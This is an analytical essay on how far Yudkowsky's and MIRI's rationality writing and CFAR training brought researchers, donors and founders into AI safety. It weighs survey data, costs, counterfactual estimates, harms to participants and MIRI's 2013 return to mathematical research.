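MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky's list of 43 numbered points about why he expected AI to kill everyone, includes his own assessment of the people he had reached. He wrote that the field of AI safety was not making real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened, and that almost all its members had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed. He had "tried really really hard to replace myself" before his health got worse, and he thought he had failed.

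Yudkowsky was looking for people who notice fatal difficulties before anyone points them out. He called this ability "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and did not know how to train it. In 2013 he had similarly told Karnofsky that if the skills he relied on had been clear enough, he would have written them up with exercises, as he had done with so many others. The Sequences therefore taught the skills he could describe, but not the one he considered most important.

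He also did not think olympiad medals would identify it. He argued that people who become famous in fields where they can quickly check their answers may be unable to do equally good work without such checks, and that paying them $5 million each would not produce great research. This undermines the 2012 plan, since contests provide very quick and clear checks.

The following year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had tried to help people along and some had made progress, but none had become specialists doing great work. He said everything depended on being able to tell good work from bad, and he did not expect more blog posts to teach that. He believed science passes from person to person, and said that a quarter of Nobel laureates had been students of other laureates, who taught them something that nobody has managed to put in a textbook. He thought HPMOR was popular because readers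 picked up a fragment of this from spending time with a fictional scientist.

If people learn research by working beside an experienced researcher, neither a five-day workshop nor a million words of essays will teach it. The largest training programmes in AI safety are now apprenticeships. MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round and ran its tenth round in the summer of 2026. It is uncertain whether apprenticeship produces better researchers, because the 123 former fellows who answered MATS's 2025 survey were disproportionately the engaged and successful ones.

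A shorter version of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, repeats Yudkowsky's view that the field of AI safety is not making real progress. It omits his passage about replacing himself, but he cut much of that section, so the omission is little evidence that he has changed his mind.

### Researchers he did not count

Some people who came through Yudkowsky's writing have nevertheless done AI safety research for years. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google when he read LessWrong and became convinced that AI risk mattered. He studied mathematics and logic textbooks that MIRI recommended, went to one of its workshops, and joined its research staff in 2014. A year later he was running the organisation, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book about the danger. Soares is a good example of what the strategy could achieve, because the essays motivated him and he then learned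 the mathematics. But he was already a capable programmer, and few readers can spend months on textbooks in the hope of a job.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and his co-authors, is another case. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* praised the paper but guessed that Yudkowsky had not learned anything new from it about the structure of the problem. As the commenter remembered it, the paper's achievement was to put an idea Yudkowsky already had into publishable form. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was adding new items to his list of dangers.

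AI safety researchers are usually judged by whether they produce results that colleagues can use, and Soares and Hubinger easily meet that standard. Yudkowsky's standard in 2022 was the ability to write a document like *AGI Ruin* from scratch, without prompting. He had little hope for anyone who had waited for someone else to supply a persuasive argument. Hardly anyone recruited through the essays could meet his standard, because the essays were written to supply that argument. One commenter doubted that Yudkowsky quite met it himself, given his early enthusiasm for AI.

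Christiano answered Yudkowsky later that month. He had worked on MIRI's problems since at least 2012 and agreed with many of the individual points, but he rejected the inference that people who had not written such a list were unlikely to contribute. He thought the document mostly served to persuade and teach, and he did not think other researchers should have prioritized writing one, since they were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere. Amodei had raised a similar objection in 2013, when he pointed out that Yudkowsky was judging other people's ability by how closely their thinking about Friendly AI matched his own.

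Yudkowsky did concede that very talented people were more likely than someone picked at random to make a central contribution, especially if they were still in their twenties, were interested and had done the reading. The people MIRI had been inviting to its summer programmes broadly fit this description.

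## How many researchers came through rationality writing and training

Nobody has kept a list of AI safety researchers and what brought them into the field. For most of the strategy's history, the evidence consists of the careers of a few people, such as Soares, and remarks by MIRI's staff about where useful people first heard of the organisation. In 2020, a large funder asked people already doing this kind of work how they had come to it.

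### What people credited in 2020

Open Philanthropy, by then the main charitable funder of AI safety, ran the survey to learn what had led people to longtermist work. This is work to protect humanity's long-term future, and much of it concerns AI risk. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers its advisers thought especially promising, and 217 replied. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, even though each person received $200 to keep or give to charity.

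Respondents first described in their own words what had enabled them to do more good than siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and picked the four most important factors. They gave 867 answers. About three fifths of the answers mentioned neither a particular person nor anything on the staff's list of organisations, writings and meeting places. Some respondents credited medical school or an altruistic temperament.

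Respondents then rated the 34 items on that list. Open Philanthropy gave an item 1 point if it had slightly helped a respondent to do good, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts if it had hindered them. If someone ticked more than one answer, Open Philanthropy averaged the points, so a respondent who said that CFAR had both helped and slightly hindered them added (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point to CFAR's total.

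The staff also multiplied each person's points by a weight, which was their advisers' guess at the value of that person's career. An answer of "helped a lot" was worth 200 points from a respondent with a weight of 20 and 2,000 from one with a weight of 200. Most weights were below 100 but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could have a large effect on the results. The staff admitted that the weights were very uncertain.

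Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, found seven influences that did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford
- Bostrom's writings
- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer
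- Yudkowsky's writings

CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI were in a second tier. They matched the leaders on some measures and did much worse on others. LessWrong's score left out Yudkowsky's writing, which respondents rated separately. CFAR received half the credit for the workshops and summer programmes it had run with MIRI.

This was a good result for the indirect strategy, because one author's essays and fiction had influenced this group about as much as whole organisations had. But the numbers behind the ranking are small. CFAR ranked fourth among all the people, organisations and writings the staff counted, with fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents naming it among their four most important factors.

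The survey also allows a rough comparison of writing with training. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that now runs LessWrong, reproduces Open Philanthropy's estimates of the cost per weighted point in a fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

| Programme | Cost per weighted point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
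| CFAR | $273 |

A point from CFAR cost about six times as much as one from LessWrong. This is unsurprising, since a workshop needs a house and several instructors, while a website can serve another thousand readers for almost nothing. LessWrong's figure also understates its cost, because its writers work mostly for free and Yudkowsky had built up much of its readership before 2017. SPARC relied heavily on volunteers, whose time the estimate leaves out. The comparison still suggests that essays were a cheaper way to influence careers than workshops.

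### What the 2020 survey missed

Rose thought most of the influences people reported had occurred between 2015 and 2018. The advisers looked for people whose promise had become clearer since mid-2017, so they mostly passed over those who had joined early and were already well known. Someone who read the Sequences in 2009 and was working at MIRI by 2014 would probably not have been invited. The survey therefore covers CFAR's busiest years fairly well, but not the period when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences and the Singularity Institute depended on them most.

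Nearly all the respondents had also gone on to work in AI safety. The sample did not include people who read the essays and considered a career in the field but chose another, or people whom the community had driven away.

The sample also extended well beyond AI safety, as the advisers recommended people working on pandemics, on emerging technologies and on building the effective altruism and rationality communities. If HPMOR inspired someone to organise rationality workshops, that counted in the survey as a success for Yudkowsky's writing, even if the workshops never produced a researcher. This is partly circular, because some of the people whose careers had benefited from recruitment were themselves working in recruitment.

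The survey risked favouring some organisations, because several advisers worked for organisations on the list and leaders of MIRI and CFAR commented on the questions. Prompting also affected the answers. Of the 50 respondents the staff looked at closely, about ten named one influence among their most important factors without prompting, then preferred a different one after seeing the list. The staff suspected that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes say whether they like it instead.

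More fundamentally, the category of Yudkowsky's works combines HPMOR and the essays on evidence with essays that argue directly that AI is dangerous. Someone who became worried after reading one of his arguments about AI came by the direct route, but the published results do not separate these readers from those who came through his rationality writing.

### A smaller share of a larger field

In the survey, Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how they had first encountered "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a phrase that covered effective altruism and the parts of rationality concerned with improving the world. The median respondent first encountered them in about 2015, at age 20. More than a quarter were 18 or younger at the time, which somewhat supports Muehlhauser's interest in reaching school pupils.

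LessWrong and HPMOR introduced a somewhat larger share of these people than of effective altruists in general. Part of this depends on how Rose classified their stories. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose credited the book and not the friend, reasoning that almost anybody could have made the recommendation but only HPMOR could have had that effect. Friends and other personal contacts played some part in 79 of the 217 introductions. No individual introduced more than two people.

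The general surveys of effective altruists cover a longer period. Many respondents care more about global poverty or animals than about AI safety, but many AI safety researchers have come through the movement. The figures below are the percentages of respondents who named each source.

| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of effective altruism through LessWrong | 39.1% | Under 10% |
| LessWrong was important in getting them involved | 44.1% | About 20% |
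| First heard through 80,000 Hours | 3–5% | 15.8% |
| 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved | About 20% | 59.2% |

LessWrong's promotion of the 2014 survey probably inflated its share that year, but the decline also appears within a single later survey. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* compares people by the year they first heard of effective altruism. LessWrong accounted for a very large share of those who heard of it up to about 2015, and a smaller share after that. Around the same time, more people began to hear of it through Slate Star Codex, a blog Scott Alexander started after years of writing on LessWrong.

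The indirect strategy's influence fell less than the table suggests if Alexander's readers count as its recruits. LessWrong helped form him as a writer, and he continued to write about reasoning for a wide public. By 2024, 8.4% of surveyed effective altruists had first heard of the movement through his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, and about a quarter thought the blog had been important in getting them involved. But the blog had also sent many people to the survey, and excluding them lowers the 8.4% figure to 4.6%.

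Open Philanthropy surveyed promising people again in 2023, and about 350 replied. When they picked their most important influences from a list, about 125 named 80,000 Hours, 90 named university groups, 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, and 40 named other writing on LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure gives these totals rounded to the nearest five. The last two groups may overlap, so between about 45 and 85 people, or 13% to 24% of the sample, named rationality's best-known writer or website as a leading influence.

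By then, the label "rationality writing" fitted these sources less well, because AI had become the largest topic on LessWrong. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post there saying that humanity would probably not survive AI and should try to fail with dignity. The researcher John Wentworth later said he would not be surprised if the post was the main reason most people who entered the field in the following year did so, a guess based on occasional conversations with newcomers. If this guess is even half right, much of the credit Yudkowsky received in 2023 was for frightening people about AI without first teaching them to reason.

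Later surveys of researchers help less with the count. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The survey was meant to study the make-up of the research community, including its members' demographics and personality traits. The fellows who answered MATS's 2025 survey had already found a training programme, so they too are a poor sample for measuring what first drew people to the field.

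The share of researchers who came through rationality writing and training can fall even as their number grows. The field had roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If 100 of the 400 had come by this route, along with one in ten of the 700 who joined later, their number would have risen from 100 to 170 while their share fell from 25% to about 15%. Other routes would have brought in the remaining 630 newcomers.

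### How many would have come anyway

A researcher who credits the Sequences might have entered the field without them. If N researchers credit rationality writing and training, and a fraction a of them would have come anyway, the number of counterfactual recruits is

N × (1 − a)

Suppose 100 researchers credit rationality writing or training with bringing them into AI safety. If 20 of them would have entered the field anyway, this route added 80 researchers, but if 70 would have, it added 30. Nobody has measured the fraction who would have entered anyway, and the evidence suggests that it has changed over time.

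Before about 2012, few people could have come across a serious argument about AI risk except through Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a small circle around them. 80,000 Hours was just starting, there were hardly any university groups, and *Superintelligence* had not been published. Someone who became a researcher after reading LessWrong in those years might easily have gone into finance or physics instead, so a fifth seems a reasonable guess for them.

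By 2018 a mathematics student at a leading university was likely to meet the argument several times. Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents to the 2020 survey had studied or were studying at one of the world's top 15 universities, and the effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were among the most influential. Thirteen of the 217 respondents mentioned coming across these ideas independently through two sources, such as Bostrom and effective altruism. The survey didn't ask about this, so the true number is probably much higher. For these people, seven tenths is more plausible than a fifth.

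The table applies both fractions to the 2023 survey.

| Respondents crediting Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong | A fifth would have come anyway | Seven tenths would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 36 | About 14 |
| 85 | 68 | About 26 |

This gives between 14 and 68 people. The count includes some who do not work on AI and some whom Yudkowsky persuaded with direct arguments about AI. It leaves out people the advisers did not know, people who entered the field too early to be invited, and people for whom the essays mattered but were not a leading influence. Because these errors work in both directions, the most likely total over the strategy's whole history is some dozens of researchers, perhaps more than a hundred. The total could reach several hundred only if most researchers in the field in 2022 had come this way, which the surveys do not support.

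Someone who would otherwise have entered the field much later is also a counterfactual recruit. Suppose that 70 of the 100 would have come anyway, 40 of them one year later and 30 of them eight years later. Adding those 30 to the 30 who would never have come makes 60 counterfactual recruits. The other 40 give the field only 40 extra years of work in total, but even one year of an able researcher's work may be valuable if dangerous AI arrives soon.

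A new recruit can also displace someone else. When MIRI could not find anyone to work on its problems, a recruit was almost pure gain. Once there were more good applicants than places, an organisation that hired a reader of the Sequences often turned away somebody nearly as good, so the field gained only the difference between the two.

Better records could narrow the range a good deal. Researchers could ask everyone publishing on AI safety, instead of an invited group, what first made them take the danger seriously and what else they had read by then. The questions would have to distinguish essays on reasoning from essays on AI. Many people still have LessWrong accounts, old emails or workshop applications with dates, which would be more reliable than their memories. If someone joined an effective altruism group two years before starting the Sequences, the essays probably deserve less of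 the credit.

Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be even more useful for comparison. CFAR and SPARC turned some people away, and those just below the cutoff should have resembled those just above it, so comparing them would also account for selection. If 20% of those just above it now work on AI safety and 15% of those just below do, the programme probably accounts for about five recruits in every hundred places. CFAR has some of the necessary data, because Open Philanthropy let it use the 2020 questionnaire to study people it chose.

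### Donors, founders and volunteers

Some of the strategy's most valuable recruits may never have done any research. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, became concerned about AI around 2009 after reading Yudkowsky online. He later helped found two research organisations concerned with catastrophic risks and became one of the field's largest donors. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This fund and two other grant programmes choose recipients through a shared system, which distributed more than $100 million in about five years, according to Lightcone Infrastructure.

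If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, $100 million pays for 50 researchers for ten years. Not all of the money was Tallinn's, and not all of it went to research. Still, one such donor could matter more to the field than all the researchers who credit a CFAR workshop. Yudkowsky had wanted to reach supporters as well as researchers, and he reached Tallinn. However, Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and Tallinn read those arguments as well as the essays on reasoning, so it is hard to say which won his support.

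Other donors have clearer ties to rationality. Scott Alexander gave $100,000 towards keeping LessWrong running in 2023, and the user drethelin later gave $150,000. The cryptocurrency developers Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, but Lightcone does not say what persuaded them. Gifts to LessWrong also partly offset the strategy's own costs.

It is harder to tell how many of MIRI's recent supporters came through rationality writing or training. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) counts 155 returning donors, who provided 62% of the money, and 195 new ones. The fundraiser missed its $6 million target, but then an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI had published a bestselling book about the danger of AI a few months earlier, which might explain many of the new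 donors. Moskovitz probably didn't come through rationality training, since the foundation he runs with his wife had stopped funding work to build the rationality community. He seems to have given to support MIRI's work at the time, which was mostly warning governments and the public.

The Future of Life Institute is the largest achievement that CFAR's supporters attribute to its alumni. In 2015, the year of Musk's pledge, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, many of them led by academics with no connection to LessWrong. If CFAR made these grants happen even a year sooner, then counting only the researchers who came through CFAR understates its contribution to the field.

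But the institute may not have needed CFAR, even though some of its founders and volunteers were CFAR alumni. Tegmark could have found volunteers among his students at MIT, and Tallinn already had the money and the motive. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, became an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, so she may also belong in the count of researchers.

### People it put off

In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist organisations, writings or meeting places. Respondents reported negative feelings about these ten more often than about the other items, and more often said that these had reduced their own positive impact. Some of the ten were among the best liked, however, and the most disliked item was not one of them. Negative answers made up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few of the 34 items.

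These figures must understate the problem, because someone who had left in disgust would not have been on the list of promising people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey from the same year, asked effective altruists what had harmed their involvement in the movement. Over half chose none of the listed influences. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to blame LessWrong, presumably because more of them had spent time there. This survey also could not reach people who had looked at LessWrong, disliked its manner and never come back.

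The association with rationality also cost some organisations money. Lightcone reported in 2024 that Open Philanthropy could no longer use money from Moskovitz's foundation to support it, because the foundation was concerned about its own reputation. Lightcone said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone had an interest in giving this account, since it was asking the public to replace the lost funding.

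### People who went to build AI

Essays that convince readers AI will be extremely powerful may lead some of them to build it. Lightcone says the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies were heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong. Its evidence includes Shane Legg's early posts on the site, a CFAR workshop that Ilya Sutskever attended in 2015 (the year he helped found OpenAI), and the many Anthropic leaders who read LessWrong or write for it.

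This evidence is uneven. Legg had been working on general AI for years before LessWrong opened, so the site cannot have drawn him into the field. Sutskever was already a leading neural network researcher, and four days of exercises probably did not change his profession. Lightcone also cited these people as proof of LessWrong's influence in an appeal for donations, which is a reason to discount the claim a little.

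There is better evidence that Yudkowsky and the Institute helped the companies get started. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Institute's annual conference on the Singularity in 2010. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023, perhaps mischievously, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many of the people building it interested in the subject and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If so, this was a serious harm by the Institute's own standards. But it came mostly from talking about AI, and the Institute would have done more of that if it had never taught rationality.

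Anthropic's staff are hard to classify as recruits or losses. The company employs many AI safety researchers, some of whom came through LessWrong, but it also builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021. People who think Anthropic makes AI safer will count its staff as recruits, while those who think it speeds up a dangerous race will count at least some of them as losses.

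Open Philanthropy's scoring system already favored one side of this argument. OpenAI reached the second tier in 2020 because employees with high weights in the survey said working there had helped them do good. Soon afterwards, several senior staff left and founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with how OpenAI was handling safety, so the survey might have produced a different result a year later.

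In the same appeal, the head of Lightcone wrote that the harm done by the wider social circle around rationality and AI safety was probably comparable in size to the good done by the field, and that he did not know which was larger. His doubt deserves some weight because he has spent years at the centre of that circle.

### Harm to participants

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account in 2021 of her time at MIRI and around CFAR. She described secrecy about research, and colleagues who believed that AI might soon kill everyone and that very few people could prevent it. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and was hospitalised. She thought the atmosphere had contributed, though others who had been there disputed how far the organisations were to blame. The strategy was meant to recruit capable mathematical researchers like her who cared about the problem, and she left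 MIRI in 2017.

In 2023 Ellen Huet reported for Bloomberg on women who described sexual harassment and abuse in the rationality community around San Francisco, and on people whose fear of AI had damaged their mental health. One of the women had read HPMOR at 14 and later moved to the area. These accounts are mostly about houses, parties and relationships rather than lessons. But the strategy had gathered young people in one place, often far from their families, and their jobs, homes and friendships could all depend on the same small group. Someone who was mistreated might have to give up all three to get away.

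The worst case is the Zizians, a small group that formed around a blogger who had attended CFAR events. The group came to see CFAR and MIRI as enemies and protested outside a CFAR retreat in 2019. In 2025 the Associated Press and other news organisations linked the group to six deaths in Vermont, Pennsylvania and California, including those of a border patrol agent and two of its members. Its beliefs combined extreme views about animals and the self with ideas from the community's discussions of decision theory. Thousands of people read the same discussions and harmed nobody, so the group is weak evidence about the teaching in general. But it shows that a programme aimed at people who take unusual arguments very seriously will sometimes attract people who act on terrible ones.

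No one has counted the less dramatic cases, such as the man who burnt out twice. Sabien guessed that at least 95% of participants came to no harm. About 1,900 people had attended CFAR's longer programmes, so even that guess would allow for up to 95 who did come to harm.

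## Was rationality training a detour from research and direct recruitment?

Dozens of AI safety researchers may owe their careers to rationality writing and training. Whether this was a good use of time and money depends on what the Singularity Institute could have achieved by spending them on research, academic papers and recruiting specialists instead. Critics were already raising this question while Yudkowsky was writing popular books on rationality and CFAR was getting started.

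### Karnofsky's complaint about goals and activities

In May 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Institute's activities had little to do with its goals. The Institute wanted to build a Friendly AI, or to develop a theory that others could use to build one, but its staff published little for a group of its size and seemed to spend most of their time on other things, such as writing LessWrong posts and running rationality training. He thought this work neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to build advanced AI. He considered the defence that a more rational public would eventually give the Institute more and better support, and that argument was one reason he wanted the Institute to test its claim to superior rationality.

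In February 2011, staff had given Karnofsky a more mixed account of how they spent their time. Yudkowsky was writing his books and Vassar was planning his panel of experts. But Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals, and two others were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence. So at least four of the seven people they described were doing something close to research. Karnofsky's description fits the payroll better, since Yudkowsky and Vassar earned $140,000 of the $226,000 paid to the four full-time employees, and neither was mainly working on AI.

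Karnofsky also thought that the research the Institute was neglecting, Friendly AI theory, would most likely turn out to be irrelevant. If it had any effect, he expected it to increase the danger by encouraging people to build AI that acts on its own instead of tools that only report answers. On his view, the Institute lost little by neglecting the theory, and its main loss was contact with the people building AI. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view of the theory would think the Institute lost much more by the detour.

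### Money and mathematicians

Muehlhauser thought the complaint was "pretty easy to answer". In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he explained that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough clever, altruistic people who cared about AI risk that a few of them would be exceptional mathematicians. The Institute had had neither until very recently, so it had concentrated on building a movement through LessWrong, HPMOR and the Singularity Summit, its annual conference. He also had the impression that the Sequences and HPMOR had done more to raise awareness of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers normally would.

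He was right that the Institute could not afford such a team. In February 2011, staff reported that it was spending about $500,000 a year, a sixth of the $3 million the team would have cost. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give higher figures of about $645,000 for 2010, $956,000 for 2011 and $1.3 million for 2012, but even the 2012 figure is less than half the cost of the team.

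But the Institute did not seem short of money for its existing work. In the February 2011 interview, staff said they had no immediate plans that required more. Tallinn, a donor, also thought it had enough for its current work when he discussed the question with Karnofsky a few months later (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money but had not shown an interest in explaining how.

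These statements do not refute Muehlhauser, because an organisation may have no use for another $100,000 and still need $3 million. But they suggest that something other than money kept the Institute from doing more small-scale theoretical work. Such work requires little spending beyond salaries, and the Institute was already paying its leading theorist to write about rationality.

In the LessWrong discussion *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, one reader asked what the Institute still needed before it could start work on Friendly AI, ten years after its founding, and why it had no timetable. A former visiting fellow replied that the people in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. Another reader thought that improving ordinary AI would be almost useless for making it friendly. The Institute had therefore ruled out practical experiments for reasons unrelated to its budget.

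Muehlhauser's answer also supports the case for outreach in general more than the case for rationality training. Speakers at the Summit talked about AI and the future, so it was part of the direct route. He credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity. The Summit made a small profit from 2010 onward. The Institute may well have needed a movement, but it was building part of one by talking openly about AI.

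Elsewhere in the reply he conceded that, as far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements from impressive people. Yudkowsky had justified the indirect strategy by saying that direct appeals had failed, but the Institute had hardly tested at least one obvious kind of direct appeal.

### Supporters who wanted AI work

The Institute's leaders had decided to hand over rationality training nine months before Karnofsky's post. When they published their strategic plan in August 2011, several supporters welcomed the decision in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*. One pointed out that the organisation was "the SIAI not the RIAI", with no R for rationality, but thought the confusion was understandable because Yudkowsky was writing rationality books and some of the most visible programmes were rationality training.

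Another reader wrote that donors to the Institute expected their money to fund AI research and related work, in which this reader included the Summit, and that most people whose reasoning improved would never do anything connected with AI. The reader also worried that, because many atheists and sceptics considered the singularity a fringe belief, linking it with rationality was more likely to make rationality look odd than to make the singularity look respectable.

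A third person thought the training might become a self-supporting programme in every major city, which would be wonderful, but that it might then take over the Institute's attention.

The objections were friendly, and the leaders agreed with the remedy. There is little evidence that the emphasis on rationality drove donors away. One reader who had given $500 in January, and had not planned to give again that summer, gave another $500 after reading the plan. But this donor praised its steps towards transparency, efficiency and contact with other organisations, and did not mention the training. According to ProPublica, contributions fell from $756,000 in 2010 to $664,000 in 2011, the year of the Minicamp and Boot Camp, then rose to just over $1 million in 2012. Peter Thiel alone had recently given $250,000 in a year, so gaining or losing one large donation could explain either change.

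Years later, a LessWrong commenter who admired the Sequences made a different complaint, arguing that Yudkowsky had written them to find geniuses and had neglected everyone else. They ran to about 1,700 pages, though the idea that people needed to pass on might take ten, so a convinced reader could only tell friends to read the whole thing. The commenter added that the essays put off people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about religion or politics but might have supported him on AI. The commenter reported persuading their own father, a religious 60-year-old with no technical background, in less than an hour.

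Someone replied that no short version existed. They said that people too ignorant to see the difficulty had tried to write one and failed, while competent people had not tried because they realized they did not know how. The commenter answered that environmentalists do not have to turn voters into scientists to get them to accept global warming.

One father is a small sample, and he had reasons to listen that a stranger would not have. But MIRI's recent book and public warnings are close to what the commenter wanted. It is hard to know whether such a book would have worked in 2008, before readers had capable AI systems to try.

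### The cost in years and money

The Institute did not keep separate accounts for its rationality work, so any estimate of the cost is partly guesswork. The table covers November 2006 to the end of 2012.

| | On record | Guess at the share for rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's time | The Sequences took about two and a half years; he began HPMOR in 2010 and was writing two books by 2011 | 3 to 4.5 of about 6 years |
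| His pay while writing the Sequences | About $80,000 a year from 2008 and roughly a sixth less before | $100,000 to $190,000 |
| The Institute's spending, 2010 to 2012 | $2.9 million | $440,000 to $870,000 |
| Other staff time, 2010 to 2012 | Staff ran the Minicamp and Boot Camp in 2011 and helped launch CFAR in 2012 | 2 to 4 working years |

The guess for 2010 to 2012 leaves out $736,000 of spending, on the assumption that the Summit cost about as much as the Institute earned from its programmes. It assigns between a fifth and two fifths of the remaining $2.2 million to rationality, including Yudkowsky's pay and other staff time in those years. Adding his earlier pay brings the total to between about $0.5 million and $1.1 million.

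That is less than half the cost of one year of the $3 million research team that Muehlhauser had in mind, so the Institute could not have paid for the team with the money saved by never teaching rationality. The Institute also lost money to theft in 2009, when two former employees stole $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. By July 2012 it had won judgments against both but recovered only several thousand dollars.

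CFAR's later costs are harder to assign. Participants paid for much of the training, but CFAR also needed donations, some from people who might otherwise have given to MIRI.

Yudkowsky's time was the larger loss, because almost nobody else was working on Friendly AI in those years. He still did some work on the subject. In 2010 he published a paper on timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices, and many of the Sequences are about minds and AI. But around that time, a LessWrong commenter defending the Institute's slow progress wrote that Yudkowsky had chosen to focus on rationality over research for nearly four years. Even after the Sequences ended, he took time off from MIRI's direct work to write new chapters of HPMOR in 2013, while MIRI continued to pay his salary.

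It is hard to judge how much was lost in those years. Losing three or four years of Yudkowsky's work was a very large loss if he was right in his later judgement that scarcely anyone else could do the work he thought important, but a small one if Karnofsky was right about the theory. The kind of AI that companies went on to build supports Karnofsky's view, because hardly any of MIRI's later theory applies to it directly. But researchers still use some of the concepts Yudkowsky developed while thinking about such problems, and he might have developed more in that time.

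### The return to mathematics in 2013

In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it had gone from three activities to one, research. CFAR had taken over rationality training, and Singularity University, a company that teaches executives about new technology, had acquired the Singularity Summit. MIRI's research would give priority to mathematical problems in Friendly AI. MIRI would also do less public outreach, partly because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do more and had a prestige that it could not match.

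Much of the work would happen at small workshops costing about $5,000 each. Four people had attended the first, in November 2012. They worked on the logician Alfred Tarski's 1930s result that a formal language strong enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They found that a system can come very close to describing its own beliefs if it gives statements probabilities instead of calling each one true or false. The finding was relevant to an AI that has to reason about itself. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft on its blog, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians had commented on it.

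MIRI cited this as a sign that mathematicians might work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it mattered for the world. If MIRI was right, the case for the indirect strategy is weaker, because such people needed someone to state the problems rather than teach them rationality first. In April 2013, Yudkowsky was still drafting his explanation of the problem that comes from Löb's theorem.

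One can read the change as the end of a successful first stage. MIRI reported that it had largely achieved the short-term goals of its 2011 plan. Its staff later said that they had tried to establish communities concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving from 2006 to 2012, and had made technical research their main work from 2013. By then MIRI had more donors and some able young mathematicians who knew its problems. Muehlhauser had stated the conditions for a research team in 2012, and on this reading MIRI was beginning to meet them a year later.

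The same facts could also be read as an admission that MIRI had been away from its proper work for too long. It had not met the conditions. Its spending fell to $702,000 in 2013, after it gave up the training and the Summit, and did not pass $2 million a year until 2017. MIRI was unsure whether it would hire any mathematicians in 2013, and said very few people could contribute to research on strategy. It went ahead because small workshops were a cheap way to find out what worked, though they would have cost almost as little in 2008.

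A workshop differs from a research team, so Muehlhauser's conditions may still have been right for the larger project. But the Institute's leaders set no target in advance, so they could have declared the first stage complete in 2010, or in 2016, with about as much justification.

MIRI stopped running rationality training in 2013 but continued to use writing about rationality to find people. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had become more confident in the indirect strategy during the year. MIRI had distributed more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters of HPMOR, and he guessed that between 100 and 400 people a month were going on to read the rest online. He planned more chapters, more paperbacks and an electronic edition of the Sequences.

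Muehlhauser could compare this with some direct outreach from the same year. He estimated that talks about superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies had reached about 145 people, but he had no specific evidence that they had produced anything beyond contact with existing supporters. A talk to about 50 people at a meeting of effective altruists brought in donations. He concluded that the gap between what most people know and what MIRI believed was too large to cover in one talk. This is some evidence for the indirect strategy, but the talks were single events held only a few months earlier, while people had been reading the essays and novel for years. The comparison also leaves out approaches to specialists, which MIRI counted as research.

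### Direct routes that could have started early

Academic papers would have been the easiest thing to start in 2006. The Institute's output rose quickly once its leaders made papers a priority. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reports that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, counting a few that publishers had delayed. The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four more papers aimed at journals, two still under consideration, and four chapters in an academic book on the singularity.

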